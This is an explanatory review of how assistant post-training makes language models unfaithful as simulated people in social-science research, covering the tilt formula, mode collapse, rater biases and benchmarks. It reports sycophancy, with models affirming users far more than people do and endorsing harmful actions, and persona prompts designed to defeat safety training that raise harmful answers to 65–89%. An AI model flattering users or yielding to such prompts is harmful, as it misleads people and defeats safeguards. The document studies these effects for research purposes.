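# How helpfulness and harmlessness training distorts the social behaviour of simulated people

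## Language models as stand-ins for people

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Much of that text records what people say, choose and argue about, so researchers and companies have begun to use these models in place of human subjects, whose answers are far more expensive to collect. A model may be asked to answer a survey as a retired teacher, play one side of a bargaining game, argue as a partisan in a debate, or complain as a customer whose parcel is late. Early results were somewhat encouraging. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) cites a test across 70 preregistered experiments in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, predicted 91% of the variation in average treatment effects (how far each experimental change moved people's answers on average), after a statistical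 adjustment.

Nearly all the models in these studies have been trained beyond text prediction to act as assistants that are helpful to the user and unwilling to cause harm, and such assistants behave differently from the general public. If a model still behaves like an assistant when it plays a role, a simulated customer will be too patient and a simulated voter too reasonable, and a researcher may mistake an effect of the training for a fact about people. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) observes that almost all of the simulation literature relies on such models, on the unstated assumption that the further training does not make them less like people.

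### From text predictor to assistant

A base model has had only the first stage of training. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), written p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁). To produce text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. This stage of training favours polite people over rude ones, or right answers over wrong ones, only to the extent that they are more common in the training text. A base model that receives a question may well continue with a second question, because the web has many lists of questions.

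Post-training is all the training that comes after this stage, and a tuned model is one that has been through it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI post-trained its base model GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then trained the model to imitate these answers on roughly 13,000 prompts, a step called instruction tuning. The contractors then ranked alternative answers from the model, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

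The ranking and reinforcement steps make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known kind of preference training. The contractors preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters tuned this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a later method that learns from the preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

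Developers have since added other kinds of training. Safety training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests and avoid abusive language. Reasoning training has the model write out intermediate steps and rewards it when its final answer, for example to a mathematics or programming problem, is correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that post-training in industry now serves many goals beyond its original one.

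Researchers had already tried at length to define alignment before the formula behind "helpful and harmless" appeared. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed calling an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful system clearly attempts the task, an honest one gives accurate information and expresses the right amount of doubt, and a harmless one, among other things, is not offensive and politely refuses to assist in dangerous acts. They chose the words partly because they are easy to remember, and conceded that all three criteria are somewhat subjective and that they conflict.

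A few months later Anthropic collected training data for two of the words, "helpful" and "harmless". For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers talk with a model that offered two replies at each turn. On the helpfulness task, workers picked the better reply. On the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so that the model could be trained to avoid it. A preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, but mixing the sets largely fixed this. *Constitutional AI* (2022) then used feedback from an AI model to make purely helpful assistants harmless as well.

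These models learned their idea of good behaviour from the people involved in training them. Bai and colleagues deliberately let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits GPT-3 to the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers, not to human values in any broader sense.

Both teams checked whether the new training damaged the models' abilities, an effect they call an "alignment tax", but they mostly used tests with right answers, such as reading comprehension and trivia. Bai and colleagues found that their larger models generally improved, and concluded that there was little reason to deploy a model without such training. That seems right for an assistant, but these tests don't show whether the training suits a stand-in, which may need to be ignorant, rude or uninterested in the question. *Balancing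 Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) addresses this concern and hypothesizes that each of the three aims will change simulated survey samples in predictable ways.

### Building a simulated person

The simplest way to simulate a person is to have a language model complete an unfinished sentence about a named character. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) used this method. In one example, the prompt describes an offer of money that Ms. Huang must accept or reject and stops at the point where she decides. The program then records the probability of each word. Changing the title and surname creates a new participant, and the team had a pool of 1,000.

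More elaborate simulations combine a persona prompt (a description of the person the model should play), a memory and a set of possible actions. The best-known early example is Smallville, a small video-game town with 25 residents, described in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). It ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. The simulation started with a one-paragraph description of each resident. John Lin's describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, and lists his family and neighbours.

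As the game runs, the program adds whatever John perceives to a dated list of memories. The list soon outgrows the prompt, so the program scores every memory and passes on only the top ones. The score is the sum of three numbers, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

- recency, which decays by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the program last retrieved the memory;
- importance, a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model itself supplies (2 for cleaning a room, 8 for asking a crush on a date);
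- relevance, the similarity in meaning between the memory and the present situation.

Two or three times a day, once enough important things have happened, the model also writes "reflections", general conclusions about the resident and others, which are added to the list. It drafts a plan for the day. At each step it writes a sentence describing what the resident is doing, and the game engine turns this into movement or talk.

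So one tuned model generated the dialogue, rated the importance of events, and produced the conclusions on which residents later acted. Its training could have affected any of these steps. Smallville's setup is typical. According to a critical review by Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, most such simulations steer the model only through prompts, without changing its internal settings, so every resident has the same post-training.

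A model can also stand in for people by forecasting their behaviour instead of playing them. For example, it can estimate what share of players would turn down two dollars out of ten, much as an economist might. However, a model may correctly describe a common human mistake and still not make it when it plays a human. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on econometric method, requires that researchers who substitute simulated answers for human ones in their calculations use simulated answers that reproduce the human ones without measurement error. It recommends collecting at least some real responses and using the simulated subjects to amplify them.

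Behavioural fidelity, meaning how closely simulated behaviour matches that of the people it stands for, also depends on whether the target is a person or a group. A model can be better at predicting individuals and still describe the group less accurately. Suppose 60% of a town would answer yes to a question and 40% no. A model that answers yes for everybody is right about 60% of individuals but makes the town look unanimous. A model that answers yes at random 60% of the time gets the town's split right but matches individual residents only 52% of the time on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Aher and colleagues aimed to simulate groups. Whereas the Turing test requires a machine to pass for one person, their "Turing Experiments" require it to reproduce a representative sample of participants.

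### Two meanings of alignment, and four effects

"Alignment" has two meanings in this literature. Askell and colleagues use it to mean agreement with intended values. In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026), "behavioral alignment" is the degree to which simulated subjects decide as human participants do. Improving one kind of alignment can reduce the other. A model that never loses its temper is closer to what its makers intended, but it is less accurate as a simulation of delayed passengers. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* identifies the suspected problem in its title as a normative bias, which is a tilt towards what people approve of, or what textbooks call correct, and away from what people do.

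The alignment effect is the difference that post-training makes to a model's behaviour. Researchers measure it by giving the same task to a base-tuned pair, which is a base model and the tuned model its developers made from it. Suppose each model plays 100 diners whose soup arrives cold. If 40 of the base model's diners complain and 10 of the tuned model's do, the alignment effect is 30 fewer complaints. To tell whether this is also a loss of fidelity, researchers need to know how many real diners complain.

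Simulated people can differ from real ones because of whose writing and ratings trained the model, as well as how it was trained. This is called a source-population effect. For example, a simulated diner in Tokyo might leave a 20% tip because so much of the training text is American. The influence of the writing is already present in the base model, but the influence of the ratings arrives with post-training. Researchers who compare a base model with its tuned version will therefore count the raters' tastes, perhaps those of 40 contractors, as part of the alignment effect unless they also vary the raters. Taillandier and colleagues likewise insist on distinguishing between the skew a model gets from its original text and the narrowing that later tuning adds.

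A sampling effect concerns which people the simulated sample is meant to represent and how well it represents them. If a library wants to know whether the town would like longer opening hours but writes persona prompts only for its card holders, the answer will be inaccurate even if each persona is lifelike.

An interaction effect appears only when agents influence one another. For example, ten simulated neighbours might be lukewarm about a street party when asked separately, but all volunteer to bring food when put in a group chat with one enthusiast. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that group size is itself a key driver of how agents behave, an effect that no test of a single agent would reveal.

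### Two early warnings

The effects of helpfulness and harmlessness training are hard to tell apart in Smallville, a simulated town. Park and colleagues gave one resident, Isabella Rodriguez, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party and ran the town for two game days. Twelve other residents heard about the party and five came. The researchers then checked the run for odd behaviour and found that residents could be excessively polite. Mei Lin would greet her own husband formally, ask politely about his day and end by telling him it had been good talking to him. Other residents suggested ideas for the party that did not suit Isabella's character, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. She rarely said no, and eventually said she was interested in English literature. Park and colleagues listed all this under "possible effects of instruction tuning".

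"Generative Agents" included no base model for comparison, so training is only a possible cause of the residents' agreeableness. Isabella's character included a passion for making people feel welcome, so some of her agreeableness may have come from her persona. Her drift towards literature built up over repeated conversations, so it looks at least partly like an effect of the interaction. The residents were also not uniformly obliging. Seven of those invited to her party stayed away; three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but never planned to go.

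The paper's formal evaluation could not have settled the question either, because it measured believability, and people can find a character believable even if it is more courteous than anyone they know. A hundred human judges ranked interview answers by how believable they were, and placed the full system's answers above those that crowdworkers wrote in the same roles.

Aher and colleagues reported numerical results and had something closer to a control. They tested the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the median of many guesses is often close to the truth even when individual guesses vary widely. In the classic case, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, and the median was less than 1% off. Aher and colleagues asked simulated participants general-knowledge questions, telling them to consult nothing and to guess if unsure. The results below include runs of davinci, the largest GPT-3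 model without assistant training, from the paper's July 2023 version. Each cell gives the median answer, with the spread between the 25th and 75th percentiles in brackets.

| Question | Truth | Humans | davinci (base) | gpt-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) | 660 (0) |
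| 100 °C in Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) | 212 (0) |
| Earth days in a Martian year | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 343 (0) | 340 (0) |

A spread of zero means that at least half of the simulated people gave the same answer. The team called this a "hyper-accuracy distortion". It also appeared outside the experiment. When the team asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how far away the moon is, the child in the story divided 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour and got 3,982 hours.

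The base model does not match human answers perfectly. Its answers vary too much on some questions and too little on others, and it is far off on the Fahrenheit conversion. But its answers are wrong and scattered, as people's are, while the later models' answers are neither wrong nor scattered. Aher and colleagues suspected that this difference came from the training that makes models more truthful, and their results were consistent with that. They could not show it because OpenAI had not released the details of how its models differed. GPT-4 in particular differs from davinci in more than its helpfulness and harmlessness training.

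The same paper is also evidence against judging all tuned models alike. In its other three experiments, the largest model tested reproduced the human finding, and smaller models did worse. One of these was Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which an experimenter orders participants to give what they believe are electric shocks. In the original, 26 of 40 people continued to the end, compared with 75 of 100 in the simulation. Any harmlessness training the model had received did not make most of the simulated participants refuse.

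There is no settled name for the effects of assistant training that persist when a model plays a role. "Residual alignment effect" is descriptive but not an established term. Park and colleagues wrote of instruction tuning, and Aher and colleagues of a distortion. Taillandier and colleagues use "alignment effects" and "post-training alignment artifacts", and they call the tendency to agree with whatever cues the user gives "sycophancy bias". They also use "average persona convergence" for the tendency of differently described agents to end up alike, but they trace this mainly to pretraining text, so the term is a poor synonym for the others.

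## How preference training changes what a simulated person does

Preference training makes a model more likely to give replies that raters like and less likely to give ones they dislike. Raters mostly judge an assistant's replies, but researchers later have the same model play a jealous husband or a cheated business partner. A short formula gives the size of the change in probability for the best-known form of preference training.

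### The exponential tilt

In the reinforcement step of RLHF, the algorithm usually maximises the average reward of the model's replies minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model as it stood before this step. The penalty is a coefficient, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give the top-scoring reply every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that with the penalty the best possible model is

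π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where

- x is a complete reply;
- π₀(x) is the probability that the reference model gives this reply;
- r(x) is the reward for the reply;
- β is the strength of the penalty, so a small β lets the reward dominate;
- Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1;
- π*(x) is the probability of the reply after training.

Training therefore multiplies each old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) calls this an "exponential tilt". Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the old model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

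In an invented example, a simulated business partner has just been betrayed. Under the base model, the partner retaliates 55% of the time, forgives 30% and withdraws from the partnership 15%. Raters like forgiveness best, so the rewards are 0 for retaliating, 1 for forgiving and 0.5 for withdrawing. If β is 0.5, the three weights are 0.55 × e⁰ = 0.55, 0.30 × e² ≈ 2.22 and 0.15 × e¹ ≈ 0.41. They add up to about 3.17, and dividing each weight by this total gives the new shares.

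| | Reward | Base model | Tuned, β = 0.5 | Tuned, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliates | 0 | 55% | 17% | 3% |
| Forgives | 1 | 30% | 70% | 91% |
| Withdraws | 0.5 | 15% | 13% | 6% |
| Retaliates at least once in five betrayals | | 98% | 61% | 14% |

Withdrawing becomes rarer even though raters prefer it to retaliating, because forgiving becomes more likely at the expense of both. The last row shows how this shift adds up over five betrayals. The base model's partner almost certainly retaliates at least once, while the most heavily tuned model's partner usually doesn't retaliate at all. The chance that the partner forgives all five betrayals rises from 0.2% with the base model to 17% and then 62% with heavier tuning. These figures treat the five responses as independent, but in a real game each response changes what the other player does next, which could widen or narrow the gap.

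The formula describes training that reaches its optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping early, and treats such limiting results as only suggestive of what happens in practice. The reference model has usually already been instruction-tuned, so the difference between a base model and its tuned version includes the effect of instruction tuning as well as the tilt. Nobody can calculate a commercial model's tilt without knowing its reward model and β.

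### Mass-covering, mode-seeking and collapse

Besides shifting the average, training can make simulated people too alike. The usual explanation starts with KL divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions. Let p be the target distribution and q the model's. The forward divergence, KL(p‖q), averages log(p/q) over what the target produces. If people often retaliate and the model never does, it is infinite. Minimising it is called "mass-covering" because the model must give some probability to everything in the data. The reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), averages log(q/p) over what the model produces, so leaving out a behaviour increases it much less. In the betrayal example, a model that never retaliated and kept the other two options in proportion would have a reverse divergence from the base model of only 0.80. Minimising the reverse divergence is called "mode-seeking" because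 the model may concentrate on one peak (mode) of the target and miss the others.

Learning to imitate examples, as in instruction tuning, minimises the forward divergence from those examples. KL-regularised reward training minimises the reverse divergence from the tilted distribution π*. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves both results. RLHF is mode-seeking in this sense, but that may not be why it narrows a model's behaviour.

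GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this conclusion doesn't follow. The contrast between covering and seeking holds when a model is too simple to match its target, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to come close to a complicated target, and a perfect match minimises both divergences. If the trained model is narrow, the likelier reason is that the target π* is narrow. They work this out from the ratio between two replies, a and b:

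π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If two replies start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a value the team describes as commonly used, the better-rewarded reply ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, the ratio stays the same whatever β is, so a rare answer doesn't become more common relative to a common one. When the rewards and the starting probabilities favour different replies, which reply ends up more likely depends on β. In the betrayal example, retaliation stays more common than forgiveness only if β is above about 1.65.

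These proofs assume that training finds the exact optimum. They also define variety in a way that suits assistants better than simulated people. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as multimodal if all the *high-reward* replies are likely. A model that forgave in twenty different ways and never retaliated could pass that test but would still be a poor stand-in for people.

Raters often disagree about which reply is better. According to Korbak and colleagues, the labellers who trained OpenAI's GPT-3 assistants agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons. If 70% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, want the trained model to give A 70% of the time and B 30%. They prove that ordinary RLHF generally misses this target, even with a reward model that represents the raters perfectly,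 because the result also depends on how often the reference model, the model before RLHF, chose each reply. With β = 1, if the reference model chose A 80% of the time, the trained model chooses it 90% of the time. If the reference model chose A only 1% of the time, the trained model chooses it about 2% of the time, despite the 70% majority.

In the extreme case, which they call "preference collapse", the model virtually ignores one side. The proof assumes a standard model of choice (Bradley–Terry), in which the difference between two rewards determines the share of raters who prefer each reply, and again assumes perfect optimisation. In experiments with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model's preference between two random replies was very often close to 0 or 100%, which is where collapse happens. The team suspects that much of this is due to differences in length,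 since every extra word makes a reply less probable. If so, the finding may not carry over to a simulated player who only has to answer "share" or "keep".

Xiao and colleagues argue that the base model has too much influence on assistants. Someone simulating people may think it has too little, because the base model is the part that learned from records of what people do. Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which produces replies in proportion to exp(r). For the betrayed partner, it would produce about 19% retaliation, 51% forgiveness and 31% withdrawal, whatever the base model did. Those shares match the raters' opinions of the three responses, but they could be far from how betrayed people respond.

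The formula fits the accounts in two other papers, though they seem to disagree about the penalty's role in collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising average reward and holds that the KL penalty only works against it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, because any option with some probability before training keeps some afterwards. However, a remaining probability of 10⁻⁴³ would satisfy that proof, and a simulation of a thousand people would almost certainly never contain an option that rare.

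Reward training may not be the only source of uniformity. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test in which tuned models had to choose evenly among options. They gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, and for some prompts the gap between options was too large to close at any permitted sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness). The paper links this to post-training aimed at following instructions. A researcher who calls such a model once for each simulated resident of a town can get the same opinion from every resident, even if the model can correctly describe how opinion in the town is divided.

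### What raters reward

The tilt amplifies whatever the reward favours, so the outcome depends on the raters' tastes. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined a taste that has little to do with kindness. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so the team suspected that raters favour typical replies, a tendency they call typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a public set of ratings, where both replies answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. They then checked whether the reply to which a base model gave a higher probability also had the higher helpfulness score.

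The paper modelled the reward for a reply as its true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. An α of zero would mean no bias towards probable text. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so of two equally useful replies, the more probable one tended to get the higher reward. Some of this apparent bias may be good judgement, because equally correct replies can still differ in clarity, and clearer text may also be more probable.

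Putting this reward into the tilt formula raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, which makes common replies more common at the expense of rare ones. Zhang and colleagues name social simulation as a task where this matters, since many replies may be equally good and the most typical is then favoured. For the betrayed partner, typicality bias works against forgiveness. As an illustration, if raters had no other preference, an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.5 would raise retaliation from 55% to about 75%, because it was already the most common response. (The α comes from ratings on a different scale.) Typicality bias could help explain why simulated people are alike, but not why they are nice. The claim that it plays a central role in the narrowing of today's models is plausible, but the HelpSteer measurement alone doesn't establish it.

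Raters' preference for agreement pushes models toward niceness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes sycophancy, which includes flattery as well as agreement, to human tendencies that the written criteria for raters often don't cover. Even when a developer asks for accurate and useful replies, raters may give slightly higher marks to a reply that takes their side. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government project to collect such ratings, lists sycophancy among the well-documented biases of preference data, citing earlier work by Sharma and colleagues.

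The largest recent measurement of sycophancy comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, based on requests for general advice and prompts drawn from Reddit posts (Stanford University, 2026). On a separate set of statements describing deceitful, illegal or otherwise harmful actions, the models endorsed the behaviour 47% of the time. In three experiments with 2,405 people, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a relationship. Users still preferred the sycophantic models, according to the technology news site The Decoder. If raters share that preference, they will give sycophantic responses higher ratings.

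The study compared tuned models with people and tested the models as advisers. It does not isolate preference training as the cause or show that a model playing a landlord will agree with its tenant. Applying the findings to simulated people is therefore an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, because whoever talks to a simulated person is usually in the user's position in the conversation.

A similar bias toward positive answers may appear even when there is nobody to flatter. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) compares the musical tastes of simulated survey respondents with those of real ones. OpenAI's model overstated the share of people who like a genre for 10 of 17 genres, Anthropic's for 13 and DeepSeek's for 14. For folk music, the OpenAI model's figure was 64 percentage points too high. Training that rewards positive replies would produce this pattern, but so would pretraining on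 far more text from music fans than from people who dislike a genre. The comparison does not separate the two explanations.

### Safety training

Safety training may affect a simulated person differently, because it can aim to forbid a reply rather than make it less likely. Korbak and colleagues describe a hard filter for cases such as a chatbot that must never swear. It sets the probability of every forbidden reply to zero and leaves the others in their original proportions. If retaliation were forbidden, the betrayed partner would forgive 67% of the time and withdraw 33% of the time. No persona prompt could bring retaliation back, because multiplying a probability of zero by anything still gives zero.

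Real safety training is probably somewhere between a tilt and a filter. Its most visible effect is refusal, where the model drops the role and declines to continue. Refusals can distort results even when they are easy to spot. Suppose 40 of 100 simulated drivers would swear at the other driver after a crash, and the model refuses to play 30 of those 40. A researcher who discards the refusals will find that 10 of the remaining 70 drivers swear, which is 14% instead of 40%.

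Softened hostility is harder to notice because the character stays in the conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) produced it artificially by adjusting the internal activity of a tuned model, Llama 3.3 70B, to bring it closer to its usual assistant persona. Before the adjustment, an eco-extremist character suggested vandalism and cyber attacks when asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment. Afterwards, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. The adjusted models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, and refusals rose only slightly in some of them. A reader of the transcript would see an activist with mild views and no sign of the adjustment.

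The same experiments are also evidence that safety training falls far short of blocking every harmful answer. Without a persona, the three open models tested gave harmful answers to 0.5% to 4.5% of harmful questions. With prompts that assigned a persona likely to comply, the rate rose to between 65% and 89%. Those prompts were designed to defeat safety training, unlike a prompt for a rude customer, but they show that the models could still produce cruel replies. For at least some models, the results count against the conjecture that safety training removes selfish or cruel options from a simulated person's choices altogether. They are compatible with a weaker claim, that such options remain but an ordinary persona prompt rarely brings them out.

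### Why a persona prompt leaves some of the tilt in place

Telling a model to play a vengeful businessman may only partly work, even if the model can play an extremist, and the tilt formula suggests why. A persona prompt changes the base model's probabilities, but the reward still reweights them. Suppose the description raises the base model's rate of retaliation from 55% to 80%, with 10% each for forgiving and withdrawing. With the same rewards as before, the tuned model retaliates 44% of the time at β = 0.5 and 11% at β = 0.25. The vengeful partner retaliates more often than the ordinary one, but much less often than the description calls for.

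This calculation assumes that the rewards stay the same when the model is playing a part. Raters who had asked for a convincing villain might give a villainous reply a top rating, and a model trained on many such ratings could learn to treat fiction differently. Researchers have to test how far rewarding an assistant's manners also changes the characters it plays, and some of the evidence comes from examining the models' internals.

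Lu and colleagues had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost. For each role they averaged the model's internal activity over its answers, then found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models this direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to evaluators, analysts and consultants. The model's default assistant was almost at the extreme of the evaluators' end. They defined the "Assistant Axis" as the default assistant's average activity minus the average for the roles the model fully adopted.

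Roles similar to the assistant often failed to replace it completely. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it in China. After the team shifted the model's internal activity away from the assistant persona, it said it was born in São Paulo. The Alibaba answer is easy to catch in a simulation, but it would not be easy to tell when a simulated person had kept the assistant's patience or tact.

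This axis partly predates post-training. When Lu and colleagues pushed two base models towards the assistant's end of it, the models' descriptions of themselves shifted towards supportive professions such as therapist and consultant, and towards traits such as friendly and kind. The assistant seems to draw on helpful people already in the training text. A simulated nurse may therefore be harder to separate from the assistant than a simulated pirate, because the nurse already resembles it, but this is still a conjecture.

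*Many Are My Names* (2026) distinguishes playing a character from writing about one. Internal features that represent the assistant's traits were active when a model played a role but absent when it wrote a character in a story. Strengthening or weakening some of those features affected the role-played characters but not the story characters. If this holds widely, asking a model to continue a story about Ms. Huang may produce a character with fewer of the assistant's traits than telling it to be Ms. Huang. However, a story prompt doesn't guarantee a realistic character, since GPT-4 was writing a story when its five-year-old correctly calculated the driving time to the moon.

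Personas do influence decisions. *ANIMASK* (2026) compares what six models did in story worlds with and without a character description. The persona and the model's own tendency conflicted at roughly one decision point in four. In those cases, five of the models followed the persona 54% to 68% of the time, and Gemini followed it 36% of the time. In one story, the described character investigated and confronted people, while the model without a description waited or approached cautiously. These figures probably overstate the influence of persona prompts, because the analysis left out characters whose description had no detectable effect (17% to 34% of them, depending on the model). The paper also compares prompts rather than a base model with its tuned version, so the model's own tendency may come partly from pretraining.

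The assistant's influence may also vary within a single conversation. Lu and colleagues found that post-training ties a model only loosely to its assistant persona. In long conversations with simulated users, the models stayed close to the persona while helping with code, and drifted away when users disclosed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in how close the next reply was to the persona. Practical, clearly bounded requests, such as a survey question with five permitted answers, kept the models closest to it. If the pattern extends to role-play, a simulated friend could respond to news of a bereavement much as a person would, then reply like an assistant again when the next message asks for a rating from one to five.

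## Two large benchmarks of simulated human answers

If preference training shifts a model towards replies that raters like, tuned models should predict human behaviour less well than base models across many kinds of task. Two large benchmarks compare the two kinds of model, and their results seem to conflict. On Psych-201, base models do better than the tuned models made from them in almost every comparison. On SimBench, tuned models with more than about 10 billion parameters usually do better than their base models, and the top-ranked models are tuned.

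### Psych-201: predicting each response

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a collection of psychology experiments that researchers contributed in response to a public call. It contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. Each record is a transcript of everything one person saw and did in a session. In one experiment, participants read a series of compound words and press E if the word exists in English and R if it doesn't. The participant in the paper's example accepted "bloodshed" and rejected "bunkpunk", but wrongly rejected "seaplane".

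The team gave such transcripts to a model and recorded how much probability it assigned to each response the participant actually made. A model that only knew English would be confident of an E after "seaplane", but a good model of people has to allow for mistakes. The measure is the average negative log-likelihood (NLL):

NLL = −(1/N) · Σ log p(yᵢ | everything before yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the participant's i-th response and N is the number of responses. A response to which the model gave a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the sum, one at 50% adds 0.69 and one at 10% adds 2.30. Lower is better, and confident mistakes cost the most. The best model was the base model Qwen2.5-72B, with an average of 1.557, which is equivalent to giving every response a probability of about 21%. That sounds poor, but some of the tasks ask for free word associations, where thousands of answers are possible.

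Binz and colleagues compared base and tuned models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. For each experiment they calculated Cohen's d, the difference between two models' average losses divided by the standard deviation of the losses, and then averaged d over the experiments. Instruction-tuned models did worse than their base models by 0.11 on average, reasoning models by 0.14, and vision models by 0.07. The 0.11 doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

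All three average effects are below a d of 0.2, which is small by the psychologist Jacob Cohen's usual rule of thumb (0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large). If the losses follow a bell curve, a d of 0.11 means that a random loss from the tuned model is higher than a random loss from the base model about 53% of the time. However, d can be small even when one model is reliably better, because some people are much harder to predict than others, which widens the spread of losses. The direction of the effect was very consistent across model families and sizes. Psych-201 is therefore good evidence that post-training reduces fidelity, but poor evidence that the reduction is large.

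The average may also hide larger effects in particular kinds of behaviour. The loss appeared in every domain and was greatest in reasoning and psycholinguistics (the study of how people process language). Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's reasoning shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. Psych-201 includes economic games and moral dilemmas, but many of its tasks involve choosing between slot machines or judging which patch is brighter, where an assistant's kindness or tact would make little difference. The small average is therefore weak evidence of how far a tuned model would misrepresent an argument between neighbours.

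### More than lost randomness

A simple explanation for the result is that tuned models give too much probability to the answer they rank as most likely. Suppose a participant chooses the left-hand machine on 60% of trials. A model that always gives left a 60% probability has an average loss of 0.67, and one that gives it 95% has an average loss of 1.23. Both models predict left every time, so both are right on 60% of trials. If post-training only made a model's probabilities more extreme, it would raise the loss without lowering accuracy.

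Binz and colleagues checked accuracy on the experiments where participants chose from a fixed set of options, and the tuned models were also less accurate. Post-training must have changed which response some models gave the highest probability, so sharper probabilities can't be the only cause of the loss, though they may account for much of it.

The test format doesn't explain the result either. The team ran the tuned models on plain transcripts, without the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's in the conversations they were trained on. Adding the markers made the tuned models' predictions worse, most of all in the Qwen3 family.

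The gap has widened over time, at least in the Qwen family. The average d for instruction-tuned models was 0.02 for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, and the tuned models fell further behind them. Other developers' training may have changed differently over this period.

The trend might help explain why some earlier work came to the opposite conclusion. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) concluded that RLHF plays a crucial role in aligning models with human behaviour. *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen) compared three versions of GPT-3 on tasks such as judging whether a sentence is acceptable. Psych-201 shows one of its largest losses on psycholinguistic tasks like these. Early post-training may have made models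 only slightly less human-like, or even more so, but the studies also differ in their tasks and measures, so the age of the models is only one possible explanation.

### Persona prompts and individual people

Psych-201 also includes information about many participants, which Binz and colleagues used to test persona prompts. Before each transcript, they put a short interview that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results where these were available. If a persona prompt helps a model play a particular person, it should make that person's responses easier to predict.

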